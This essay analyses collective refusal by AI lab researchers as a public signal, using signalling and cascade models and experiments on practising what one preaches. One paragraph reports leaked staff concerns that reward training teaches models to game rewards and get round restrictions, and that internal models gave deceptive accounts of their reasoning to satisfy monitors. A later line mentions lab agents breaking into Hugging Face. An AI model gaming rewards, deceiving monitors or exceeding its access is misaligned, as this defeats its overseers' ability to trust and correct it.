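# Collective refusal by AI researchers as a public signal

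## Two ways a refusal to work can matter

Collective refusal by AI researchers is a proposed form of protest in which the people who build advanced AI systems jointly decline to build more powerful ones. They might resign, stop work or turn down funding, either together or under a shared pledge. The proposal mainly concerns the staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some advocates hope to slow those companies down. Others argue that a refusal by experts would matter even if it slowed nothing, because regulators and the public would learn something about the risks that they could not otherwise know. Scientists made such refusals during the Second World War and again in the 1980s, and the idea drew wide attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning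 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The usual objection is that nothing changes when a researcher quits, because the employer hires someone else and the next model comes out on about the same date. Some of those who quit partly agree. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who left Google DeepMind in the same month as Coxon left Anthropic, thought that AI was "progressing too fast" and did not want to help it along. According to Financial Express' *Want future work to be pro-human*, he granted that withdrawing his own contribution would have a very small effect, since millions of people were working toward the same goal, but insisted that this was not "no impact".

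In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (SURA is short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz flatly rejects the objection that someone else would do the work anyway. He thinks that is no excuse for helping to build something that might kill everyone. He may well be right about what a researcher ought to do, but this leaves open what effect a refusal would have.

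### Slowing the work

A refusal to work might matter through supply restriction, which means slowing a project by depriving it of the labour it needs. Its success depends on how hard it is to replace those who refuse, and the objection that employers can easily do so is weaker than it sounds. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, values good AI researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and calls them nearly irreplaceable. If a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, he argues, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure on the labs has worked partly because their leaders fear losing the ability to hire and keep talent.

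But even if a lab loses its staff, the work can go on elsewhere. Alexander imagines employees at OpenAI and Anthropic agreeing not to build a type of model that would be harder for humans to monitor. He concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it. An Anthropic employee in the online discussion *safety researchers should take public stance* wrote that they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other labs felt the same way, but saw no such coalition. The researchers' leverage may also be short-lived. Alexander thinks AI systems able to do AI research could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027.

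Suppose the objection is correct and even understated, so that a lab can immediately fill every vacancy with someone equally able and no competitor slows down. Restricting the supply of researchers then fails completely.

### Telling outsiders something

A refusal might still matter as information, by changing what regulators, legislators, investors or the public believe and therefore what they do. If all the inspectors at a dam resigned one morning and the operator replaced them by evening, the people living below the dam would have reason to worry about its safety, and they might want to send in their own engineer.

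A resignation is still evidence when the employee is easy to replace, because a quick replacement reduces the employer's loss but does not restore the salary the employee gave up. The new inspectors' willingness to take the job does not offset this evidence, since they accepted before seeing the inspection records. However, if colleagues who have read the same records decide to stay, a careful observer would count that as evidence too.

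For a refusal to work in this way, insiders must know something that outsiders do not, and must act in a way that outsiders can see. Outsiders must have some reason to believe that the act reflects what the insiders know, rather than a quarrel with a manager or a better job offer. At least one outsider must also be able to respond. Each of these four conditions can fail, for different reasons.

### What insiders know

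A frontier lab trains a model on enormous quantities of text and other data. It then trains the model further by trial and reward and tests it for abilities and faults before it sells access, if it ever does. The staff therefore see each model early. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. Their private information is what they know about a project's risks that outsiders do not.

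In November 2026, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried that training by reward can teach an advanced model to collect the reward without doing the task properly, and to get round its restrictions. The most advanced internal models had also reportedly produced deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Some sources thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly.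 OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

Insiders can also know what other insiders think. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. An outsider could not learn this by testing a released model.

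However, working at a frontier lab does not by itself give someone such knowledge. O'Callahan worked on tools for designing chips, not on the capabilities of models. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's military work, had spent three years applying machine learning to electrical grids. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she learned of Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government when the company fired American employees who had protested against it. These resignations may be good evidence of what the two engineers value, but they are weak evidence of hidden facts about AI models.

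### Which acts are refusals

Resigning is a refusal if the person leaves in order to stop doing the work, but not if they move to another lab for better pay. Stopping work while keeping the job is also a refusal, though outsiders can't always see it. The day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stay away, in what she called a personal sick-out. To outsiders it would have looked like an ordinary absence until she described it to journalists. She came to think that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike. Scientists who live on grants can refuse by declining the money, as thousands of academics pledged to do in 1985–86 with funds for the American missile-defence programme nicknamed Star Wars.

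Signing a statement is not a refusal to work. In July 2026, according to Financial Express, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but nobody had to stop work to sign it. A promise to refuse is harder to classify. One 2026 proposal sketched a conditional pledge under which researchers would step away only if enough of their peers had made the same promise. Until then, signatories would have given up little beyond stating their position.

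Leaking is not a refusal either. As far as her readers could tell, the people who spoke to Mills kept doing the work while passing on what they knew. A leak can reveal far more detail than a resignation. It can also be dangerous for the leaker. Alexander writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking, and that the accusations now seem to be false. But readers of an anonymous report cannot see who took the risk or how much that person stood to lose, so they have trouble giving the risk any weight.

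Several resignations close together are not necessarily a collective refusal. Financial Express lists five researchers besides O'Callahan who had recently left Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI over similar concerns. O'Callahan stressed that he had not joined them and called the timing a coincidence. He had had the date in mind for a while because he wanted to leave before a backpacking trip with friends. An observer could easily mistake his resignation for part of a coordinated protest.

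The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organisation, and voice is trying to persuade its members or leaders by objecting from within. Petitions and open letters are voice, resignations are exit, and strikers use voice while withholding their work. Exit can also signal dissatisfaction to the organisation, which may change its practices when enough people leave. Advocates of collective refusal by AI researchers want the signal to reach regulators and citizens outside the lab, who might act on it.

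Exit can mean giving up voice, which is the core of a dispute that ran through November 2026. Alexander and Mowshowitz both favour a global pause in AI development. Alexander doubts that it will happen, and worries that if safety-minded employees quit and the race continues, the labs will be less able to make their systems safe. Mowshowitz agrees that this would follow if all such employees left, but thinks a few departures could either help or harm safety inside the labs. He has no doubt that people who raise the alarm when they quit make a pause more likely. If Alexander is right that a pause is unlikely, a resignation is worth the lost influence only if outsiders learn a good deal from it.

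### What leaving costs, and what talking costs

Many listeners discount AI labs' warnings about their own technology. Axios' journalists observe that when a company talks of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Ordinary Americans ask why the company is racing to build the technology. Someone who stops building it does not face that question. If stopping costs them money, outsiders have a further reason to take the refusal seriously, since a person who did not believe the warning could have repeated it and kept the money.

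Frontier labs often pay employees in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Shares vest, or become the employee's to keep, on dates the company sets in advance, and an employee who leaves loses any unvested equity. For example, a researcher due $300,000 in shares at the end of her first year gets none of them if she resigns after eleven months. According to NDTV, Coxon left two months before his equity was to vest, though he could have waited. His timing is evidence that he was willing to give up money to leave, but its strength depends on the size of the sum and what else he had to live on.

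Contracts can also deter people from speaking. Employers sometimes ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. NDTV reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI on AI governance and on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), refused to sign exit terms that would have prevented him from speaking about his concerns. Had he signed, outsiders would have seen him leave without hearing why, and they could not have told his silence from that of a former employee who had nothing to report.

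### Who could respond

Coxon's resignation reached people with some power to act. Axios reported that within about a day and a half, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI kill switch and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Senator Ted Cruz, better known for wanting to beat China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after the November leaks, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the next year. None of this was legislation, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) records that in the same week one congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to give warning before Congress regulated the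 industry.

What officials can do with a refusal depends on their powers. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. The bill would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm. Any order would lapse after 45 days. A walkout by a hundred experts might transform public opinion but still fall well short of that standard, because the court would need to know what the experts had found.

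Investors can respond too, although their reasons are hard to establish. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK, but the timing alone does not show that the report caused the drop.

More generally, it is hard to judge a refusal by the reaction to it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that Coxon's announcement looked fairly innocuous, like earlier resignations over safety, and spread because the audience had changed. That summer, he says, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced a striking mathematical result, and people outside the industry had begun to think they should care about AI. If he is right, the size of the reaction is a better guide to the public's mood than to what Coxon revealed. Amodei and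 others had given similar warnings for years while keeping their jobs. The question to ask about Coxon, or about a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944, is what outsiders learned from the act that they could not have learned from words alone.

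## How a refusal can inform outsiders: the signalling model

Economists use signalling models to work out what people can learn from someone who knows more than they do. They call the informed person the sender and the observer the receiver, and ask which of the sender's statements or acts the receiver has reason to believe. Here the sender is a researcher at a frontier lab with private information about its next AI system, and the receiver is an official or voter who lacks that information. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the system's risk is either high or low.

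### Why talk conveys little

Suppose the researcher tells the official what she thinks. This is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses little or nothing by making, whether it is true or false. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker who wants exactly what her listener wants can credibly reveal everything she knows, but if their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models the cases in between, in which the speaker can in effect convey only the range in which the truth lies. The closer the two parties' preferences are, the more informative her message can be.

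For example, suppose the risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants rules whose strictness matches the risk, while the researcher wants them stricter by 0.1. He can't take her figures literally, because she would inflate them if he did. At best, they can use two messages. She says "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and he sets the strictness at the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3 she would like a strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between his two responses, so she has no reason to lie when the risk is above or below 0.3. If she wanted the rules stricter by 0.25 or more, he could learn nothing from her.

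A letter is also weaker evidence of what its signatories believe when their employer supports it. If a lab's chief executive has signed a letter about AI risk, employees who doubt its claims may sign too. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (2020) describes a similar difficulty with campaign statements and the cosponsoring of bills, since politicians of every type seem to have a reason to tell voters they share their views. The letter would be better evidence if signing it annoyed somebody whose goodwill the signatories needed.

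*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. A signed statement is close to cheap talk, although a false one may damage the signatory's reputation. A researcher who published the test results behind her warning would be much closer to verifiable disclosure. If outsiders could check those results, they would have little need for her resignation as evidence. Refusal matters most when the researcher can't show people the basis for her warning, perhaps because it is confidential or because it is a judgement that no document records.

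### What a price adds

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because it requires a sacrifice that people without the belief would seldom make. In the classic model, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

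Reaching the required level of education, *y*, raises anyone's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y*, so she won't do it if *y* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker *y*/2, so she will do it if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. The separation depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

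A resignation can pass this test because Spence counts psychic costs as well as money. A researcher who leaves early forfeits the same unvested equity whatever she believes, but if she thinks she is helping to build a lethal machine, staying distresses her, and the relief of leaving offsets part of her loss. Suppose an alarmed researcher would give up as much as $400,000 to stop, while a colleague who is merely bored would give up $50,000. If leaving costs $300,000, only the alarmed researcher goes. If it costs $20,000, they might both go, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart.

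If leaving costs $1 million, neither alarmed nor unalarmed researchers leave. A higher cost makes each refusal better evidence only while alarmed researchers are still willing to pay it. A lab that gave its staff enough unvested equity could prevent nearly all resignations without convincing anyone that its systems were safe.

A researcher doesn't have to intend her refusal as a signal. Spence's workers need not think of themselves as signalling when they get an education, and a researcher may resign only because she wants to stop. To learn from her resignation, outsiders only need to know how often people in her position would leave if the risk were high, and how often if it were low.

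### From an act to a probability

Dividing the first of these frequencies by the second gives the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the refusal is if the risk is high than if it is low:

likelihood ratio = P(refuse if risk is high) / P(refuse if risk is low)

To update an initial estimate of the risk, an outsider converts it to odds and multiplies them by this ratio. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

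Suppose the outsider initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 9. A particular researcher then signs a public warning. She had a 60% chance of signing if the risk is high and a 30% chance if it is low, so her signature doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

Suppose she resigns instead. The chance of this was 5% if the risk is high and 0.5% if it is low. The ratio is 10, so the odds of high risk become 10 to 9 and its probability rises to about 53%. Her resignation is strong evidence because of this ratio, even though she would probably have stayed in either case.

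### Sincerity and accuracy

These figures depend on an unstated assumption about how well the researchers judge the risk. Suppose that half of them become alarmed if the risk is high and 5% if it is low. One in ten of the alarmed resigns, and nobody else does. This gives the resignation rates of 5% and 0.5%. The signature rates fit the same group if about 93% of the alarmed and about 27% of the others would sign. The whole difference between 18% and 53% then comes from the sacrifice involved in resigning, which keeps out people who aren't alarmed.

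The sacrifice involved in resigning deters researchers who are not alarmed, but it does not show that the alarmed ones judge the risk accurately. Suppose a different group of researchers is worse at judging danger, so that 60% become alarmed if the risk is high and 30% if it is low. As before, one in ten of the alarmed resigns and nobody else does. The resignation rates are then 6% and 3%, a ratio of 2. Every researcher who resigns is sincere, yet her resignation raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that the risk is high only to 18%, just as the signature did.

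If some researchers are more alarmed than others, requiring a greater sacrifice might still make refusal a more accurate signal, because only the most certain would make that sacrifice. Those researchers may have seen the worst test results, or they may be people who are always certain. An outsider can't tell which from the size of the sacrifice, and would need to know what the researcher worked on and how well she has judged such things before.

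### Whose refusal counts for more

The same financial loss matters less to some people than to others. A researcher who already owns $20 million in vested shares also forfeits $300,000 if she leaves early, but she will hardly notice, so she might resign over a mild doubt or for personal reasons. Suppose that she would resign 40% of the time if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. The ratio is 4, so her departure raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 31%, compared with 53% for her poorer colleague. Lost equity also overstates what someone gives up if she leaves for a well-paid post at a campaign group or to found a rival company.

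Some refusals give outsiders almost no evidence because everyone expected them. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) studied a political leader who takes a cue from the size of a protest movement. Each potential protester has some private information about whether the current policy is bad. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to push the leader their way. Other people stay at home because they hope an uninformed leader will decide in their favour, or because they hardly care which policy wins. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough to act and who decide whether to protest based on their information. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout, and changes policy if the estimated number of protesting moderates is large enough.

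If a researcher would refuse 90% of the time whether the risk is high or low, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the outsider's probability that the risk is high stays at 10%. If twelve people walk out and ten of them have opposed every AI system since they were students, an observer should pay most attention to the other two. The ten may be right about AI, but an observer learns nothing new about this system from their walking out. By contrast, outsiders would not have predicted that someone who had spent years making AI systems more powerful without complaint would stop.

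Promoting refusal as a way to influence the public can make it less informative. A researcher who wants a pause for general reasons might join a walkout to help bring one about, even if she had seen nothing alarming in her own lab. The better known this motive is, the more outsiders should discount her refusal as a warning. They can still conclude from her sacrifice that she cares about a pause, but they have less reason to conclude that she knows something they don't.

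### The colleagues who stay

The 53% above assumes that the outsider had a particular researcher in mind before she resigned. Journalists usually report on whoever resigned. In a lab with 1,000 researchers who decide independently at the same rates, the chance that at least one resigns is over 99% even if the risk is low. Learning only that somebody has resigned therefore leaves the outsider's estimate of the chance that the risk is high at about 10%.

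The outsider needs to know how many researchers left and how many stayed. In Lohmann's (1995) *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, the policymaker learns from abstentions as well as actions. At the rates in the example, about 50 researchers should resign if the risk is high and about 5 if it is low. Five resignations are therefore evidence that the risk is low, even though all five are sincere and each would be alarming on its own. More than about 20 would be evidence that the risk is high. One colleague's decision to stay barely changes the odds, but about fifty such decisions offset one resignation.

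The arithmetic greatly overstates the evidence for low risk by making five resignations almost conclusive. It treats the decisions of the 995 researchers who stayed as independent judgments of the AI system, but many of them stay for the same reasons. They may be waiting for the same vesting date, need the job for a visa, or share Scott Alexander's view that safety-minded people do more good inside a lab than outside it. The figure of 50 assumes that one in ten alarmed researchers resigns. If shared reasons cut that to one in a hundred, the lab would lose only about five people even if the risk were high, and five resignations would no longer be reassuring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that several Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning and kept their jobs, so staying doesn't always mean disagreeing with the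 warning.

Staying is more informative when the researcher could easily leave. If the researcher with $20 million stays, the outsider's estimate falls from 10% to about 7%. If her poorer colleague stays, it falls only to about 9.6%. An observer judging a lab by its departures might do well to look at its richest employees, because money is a less plausible reason for them to stay, even though their resignations are weaker evidence than other people's.

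Advocates of refusal who treat a walkout as evidence of danger must also accept its absence as at least slight evidence of safety, because both follow from a walkout being more likely if the danger is real. The 2026 proposal for a conditional pledge suggested that the pledge would help the case for regulation even if too few researchers signed, since this would show that they were reluctant to act. That may be true, but a failed pledge could show that the industry won't restrain itself and still be weak evidence that its researchers aren't very worried.

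### Could outsiders know the rates?

In Spence's model, an employer hires people year after year, finds out how productive they are, and corrects his beliefs about what their education indicates. The model reaches equilibrium when the results of hiring agree with what he already believed. Outsiders watching an AI lab can't correct their beliefs this way. They see a few resignations over systems that differ from one another, and can't find out afterwards which of those systems carried a high risk, because a dangerous system that happens to cause no harm leaves the same record as a safe one.

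Lichtenberg counts at least five notable exits or mass statements over safety at frontier labs since 2023. Most of the earlier ones were about systems that nobody had yet built, so the lack of a catastrophe since then doesn't make them false alarms. Ordinary staff turnover gives a rough idea of how many people leave in a normal year, but only if one can separate those who left over risk from those who left for money. It can't show how many would leave if the risk were high.

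Outsiders may not need a precise ratio, though, depending on what they would do with the answer. Starting from 10%, an official who would send in inspectors at 15% needs a ratio of only about 1.6, while one who would halt training only at 50% needs a ratio of 9. Outsiders could reasonably disagree about whether a resignation has a ratio of 3 or 10 and still agree that it justifies an inspection. It is much harder to see how a resignation alone could justify a halt, because that would require confidence in a number that nobody can check.

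### When one refusal leads to another

A second refusal can add as much evidence as the first or none, depending on whether the two researchers decided independently. Suppose each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the outsider starts with odds of 1:9. If the decisions were independent, the outsider multiplies the ratios to get 9, which raises the odds to 9:9, or a probability of 50%. If both researchers resigned over the same test report, and anyone who read it would have reacted the same way, the second resignation adds nothing and the odds rise only to 3:9, or 25%.

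Most real cases would fall in between. Two researchers who read the same report have only one piece of evidence, but the second might have found a flaw in it, and her resignation suggests that she didn't. The weight of her refusal depends on how much more probable it was if the risk is high than if it is low, given that the first researcher had already refused. If it was 1.5 times as probable, the two resignations together raise the outsider's probability that the risk is high to about 33%.

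Dependence can also arise because people watch each other. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that people who sensibly learn from earlier decisions can end up copying them instead of using their own information. This run of copying is called an information cascade, and later acts in it add little information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works through a simple case in which people choose in turn whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person has a private clue about whether it is worthwhile and can see what everyone before them chose.

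In their model, applied here to researchers, each person decides in turn whether to refuse. The first follows her own clue about whether the system is safe. The second can infer that clue from her decision. If his own clue agrees with it, he does the same, and if it conflicts, he is undecided and tosses a coin. If both refuse, the third refuses even if her own clue suggests that the system is safe, because the two refusals outweigh it. The fourth knows that she would have refused whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. A hundred refusals could therefore reflect only two people's clues, or one person's clue and a coin toss.

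If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues implies that such a group eventually settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. One researcher acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the other 99 contribute very little. If all 100 had shared their clues, they would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

The model assumes that both choices are initially equally attractive, but a researcher who copies two colleagues who resign has to give up a salary, while one who copies colleagues who stay keeps it. This suggests that cascades of staying are more likely than cascades of refusal. A researcher with a worrying result may notice that respected colleagues have stayed, conclude that they know something reassuring, and stay too. Her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion from her. An outsider who counted all of them as evidence of safety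 would be badly misled.

Cascades are fragile, however, because people in them know how little evidence they rest on. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, when people see only earlier actions, a cascade continues even if it is wrong, until new information arrives from outside. If people can also see the clues behind those actions, each new clue adds to what everyone knows, and enough contrary evidence changes what people do. A researcher who explains exactly why she is leaving therefore helps her colleagues and the public to correct her if she is mistaken.

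Another kind of cascade among the audience is the availability cascade, a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain that people learn from what others appear to believe and adjust what they say in public to remain socially acceptable. Activists can set off such a cascade deliberately, with good or bad results. To limit the harm, Kuran and Sunstein proposed insulating civil servants better from mass demands for new rules and creating a scientific database that the public could easily consult.

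The claim that starts an availability cascade may be true. Lichtenberg points out that the enormous reach of Coxon's post is not in itself evidence that he was more credible than people whose earlier warnings had spread less. A million people who repeat a researcher's warning add to her evidence only if some of them have evidence of their own. They may still affect what a legislator does, since legislators have reasons to respond to public worry besides its value as evidence.

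### What coordination adds and removes

Researchers who would refuse as a group may each do nothing on their own. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) illustrates this with ten people who would all benefit from a change of regime, which happens if at least three of them revolt. Each knows how much she would lose by taking part, which can be anything from nothing to the full value of the change. She joins if that loss is below a cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how likely she is to make the difference, and so on what the others do. Three different cutoffs are consistent with everyone acting sensibly given what the others do.

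With a cutoff of zero, nobody acts because nobody expects anyone else to. With one of the other two cutoffs, each person acts with a probability of about 3.6%, and the chance that at least three revolt is about 0.5%. With the other, those probabilities are about 28% and about 57%. The three cases differ only in what people expect of each other. The people and what they stand to lose or gain are the same.

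If the ten were researchers, an outsider who saw none of them refuse might conclude that they weren't worried, when each was waiting for the others. The Anthropic employee who would probably quit with enough support at other labs may be in this position. A pledge could reveal such hidden concern by changing what these people expect others to do. It could also make the refusal easier to see. In *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, voters draw conclusions from the number of people they see taking action publicly, and they can't count researchers who quietly take a week off. When many people stop work on the same day for the same stated reason, outsiders can also largely rule out a quarrel with one manager as the cause.

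Coordination also makes refusal easier. A lab that would readily replace one researcher may hesitate to punish three hundred, and colleagues may put pressure on those who hold back. Both effects lead people who aren't alarmed to join. Suppose a researcher who would resign alone at rates of 5% and 0.5% would join an organised walkout at rates of 30% and 10%. Many more people would refuse, but the ratio between the two rates for each researcher would fall from 10 to 3.

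Outsiders can't make up for this by multiplying the ratio once for every participant, because the participants are no longer independent. If three hundred people walk out after a single vote, it is safer to treat the vote as one event and estimate how likely it was to pass. If that chance is 20% when the risk is high and 4% when it is low, the ratio is 5, and the outsider's probability that the risk is high rises to about 36%. That is lower than it would be after the lone resignation of a researcher chosen in advance.

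The design of a pledge affects how independently researchers decide whether to sign. The 2026 proposal would publish a running total of signatories at each lab, so that people could tell when a walkout was close. This encourages researchers who are afraid to go first, but it also lets later signatories copy earlier ones. If researchers signed privately and the organisers published the total only at a deadline, nobody could start a cascade, and outsiders could give each signature more weight. But undecided researchers would then have to sign without knowing whether anyone else had, which is the problem the pledge was meant to solve.

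A protest can reveal information even when people watch others before deciding whether to join. People in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989, with more than 300,000 turning out on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets these protests as a cascade that made public some of what had been hidden about the regime. Each Monday, people could see whether the crowd was larger than they had expected and decide again whether to join. Researchers who stop work for a limited time can also repeat their choice, unlike those who resign. If more of them stopped each time, and the pressure to join didn't change, outsiders would have some reason to think that concern inside the lab was growing.

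## Experiments on whether experts are believed more when they act on a warning

In the signalling model, outsiders learn from a sacrifice because people who doubted the warning would seldom make one. A careful observer would reason this way, but ordinary listeners may not notice the sacrifice, or may admire the person who made it without changing their minds about the danger. Several experiments are relevant to how listeners respond, most of them about solar panels, carbon footprints or street protests.

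### Credibility-enhancing displays

In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed the theory behind much of this work. People take many of their beliefs from others, who may not mean what they say. Henrich argued that learners should therefore look for credibility-enhancing displays, actions that people expect to benefit from if they hold a belief and to suffer from if they don't. For example, anyone can say that a wild mushroom is edible, but someone who thought it was poisonous wouldn't eat it.

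A resignation only partly fits this definition. The person who eats the mushroom gets a meal if it is edible, but a researcher who resigns early loses money even if she is right about the danger. Listeners have to infer that staying would have distressed her more.

Researchers had mainly used Henrich's theory to explain religious commitment until Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues applied it to solar power in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018).

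### Solar panels in Connecticut

Between 2012 and 2015, a campaign called Solarize offered homeowners in dozens of Connecticut towns a group price on solar panels for a limited time. A volunteer in each town, usually an official or a member of the local energy task force, encouraged neighbours to sign up. About a third of these volunteers bought panels through the programme themselves. Across 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, they recruited 62.8% more households than the volunteers who didn't.

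The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a near-final draft covering 56 towns, Kraft-Todd and colleagues had put the difference at 38%. They estimated about 19 extra installations per town, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 34.

Organisers who bought panels may also have been keener, or may have lived in towns with better installers. To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that some organisers' roofs were too shaded or faced the wrong way, which stops someone from buying panels but presumably doesn't make them less enthusiastic. When they used only the differences in buying that came from roofs, the estimate rose to 27 extra installations. This method could mislead if organisers with shaded roofs tended to live in wooded towns, where few homes suit solar panels. However, the original estimate of 19 held up when the researchers allowed for the number of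 suitable homes in each town.

The researchers then ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one, 200 participants read an organiser's appeal and learned either that he had installed panels through the programme or that he had chosen not to. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels themselves. Their average rating was 5.06 if he had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Another 1,206 participants read about rarer behaviours, such as buying only used goods or replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants, and the effect was 0.33 standard deviations. This second figure is probably a better guide to unfamiliar cases because it averages over four behaviours and a much larger sample.

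The remaining experiment, with 399 participants, shows why the organiser's action mattered. Participants also learned what he had said about solar power when he thought he was speaking in confidence. If he had installed panels but privately doubted their benefits, participants rated their own likelihood of installing at 2.46. If he had no panels but privately believed in them, they rated it at 4.89, even though this made him a hypocrite. Once participants knew his beliefs, the effect of his having installed panels fell to 0.25 standard deviations. People had mostly been using his purchase to infer his beliefs, much as the signalling model assumes.

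If this holds for AI, a trustworthy leak of what researchers say in private could have much of the persuasive effect of a resignation. A resignation would also persuade few people who suspected the researcher didn't believe her own warning. In practice they might doubt the leak too, whereas participants in the experiment had no reason to question what they read about the organiser's private views.

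But the organisers who bought panels did not sacrifice much. With the subsidies available, most buyers start to save money after a few years. Nobody compared organisers who had paid full price with organisers who had received their panels free. The results are good evidence that people are more persuasive when they do what they recommend, but they don't show that paying more to do it increases the effect.

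### Climate researchers' carbon footprints

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether the same holds for scientists. Their first paper, from 2016, reports online surveys of about 3,000 Americans, who each read one of 18 stories about a climate researcher advising an audience to save energy. The stories varied the researcher's flying or home energy use. Participants rated the researcher's credibility, which the team converted to a scale from -1 to +1. When home energy use came up after the talk, a researcher with a modest home scored 0.55 on average and one with a large, wasteful home scored 0.00.

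Flying hurt a climate researcher's credibility less than wasting energy at home did, although flying contributes far more to a researcher's carbon footprint, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* points out. Buying carbon offsets helped a researcher's reputation but didn't fully repair it, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016). Participants may have excused flying as part of the job. The public might similarly excuse an AI safety researcher for staying at a lab if they think she has to work there to make AI safer. Resigning would then add less to her credibility than a critic of the labs might expect.

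The follow-up is more relevant to AI because it measured support for public policy. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, recruited 3,646 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each read about a distinguished researcher who used either a little energy at home or a lot, and who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. His average credibility was 0.51 when he used little energy and 0.07 when he used a lot. Support for his policy, on a five-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher when he used little energy. For renewable energy, which most participants already favoured, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

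Credibility moved by 22% of the full scale, and support for most of the policies by about 5%. The credibility measure may explain part of this gap. One of the six statements participants rated was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which comes close to testing whether they had read the story. If everyone had switched from strong disagreement to strong agreement on that statement alone, the credibility score would have risen by 0.33, three-quarters of the observed difference. The policy questions don't have this problem, and participants answered them before they rated the researcher.

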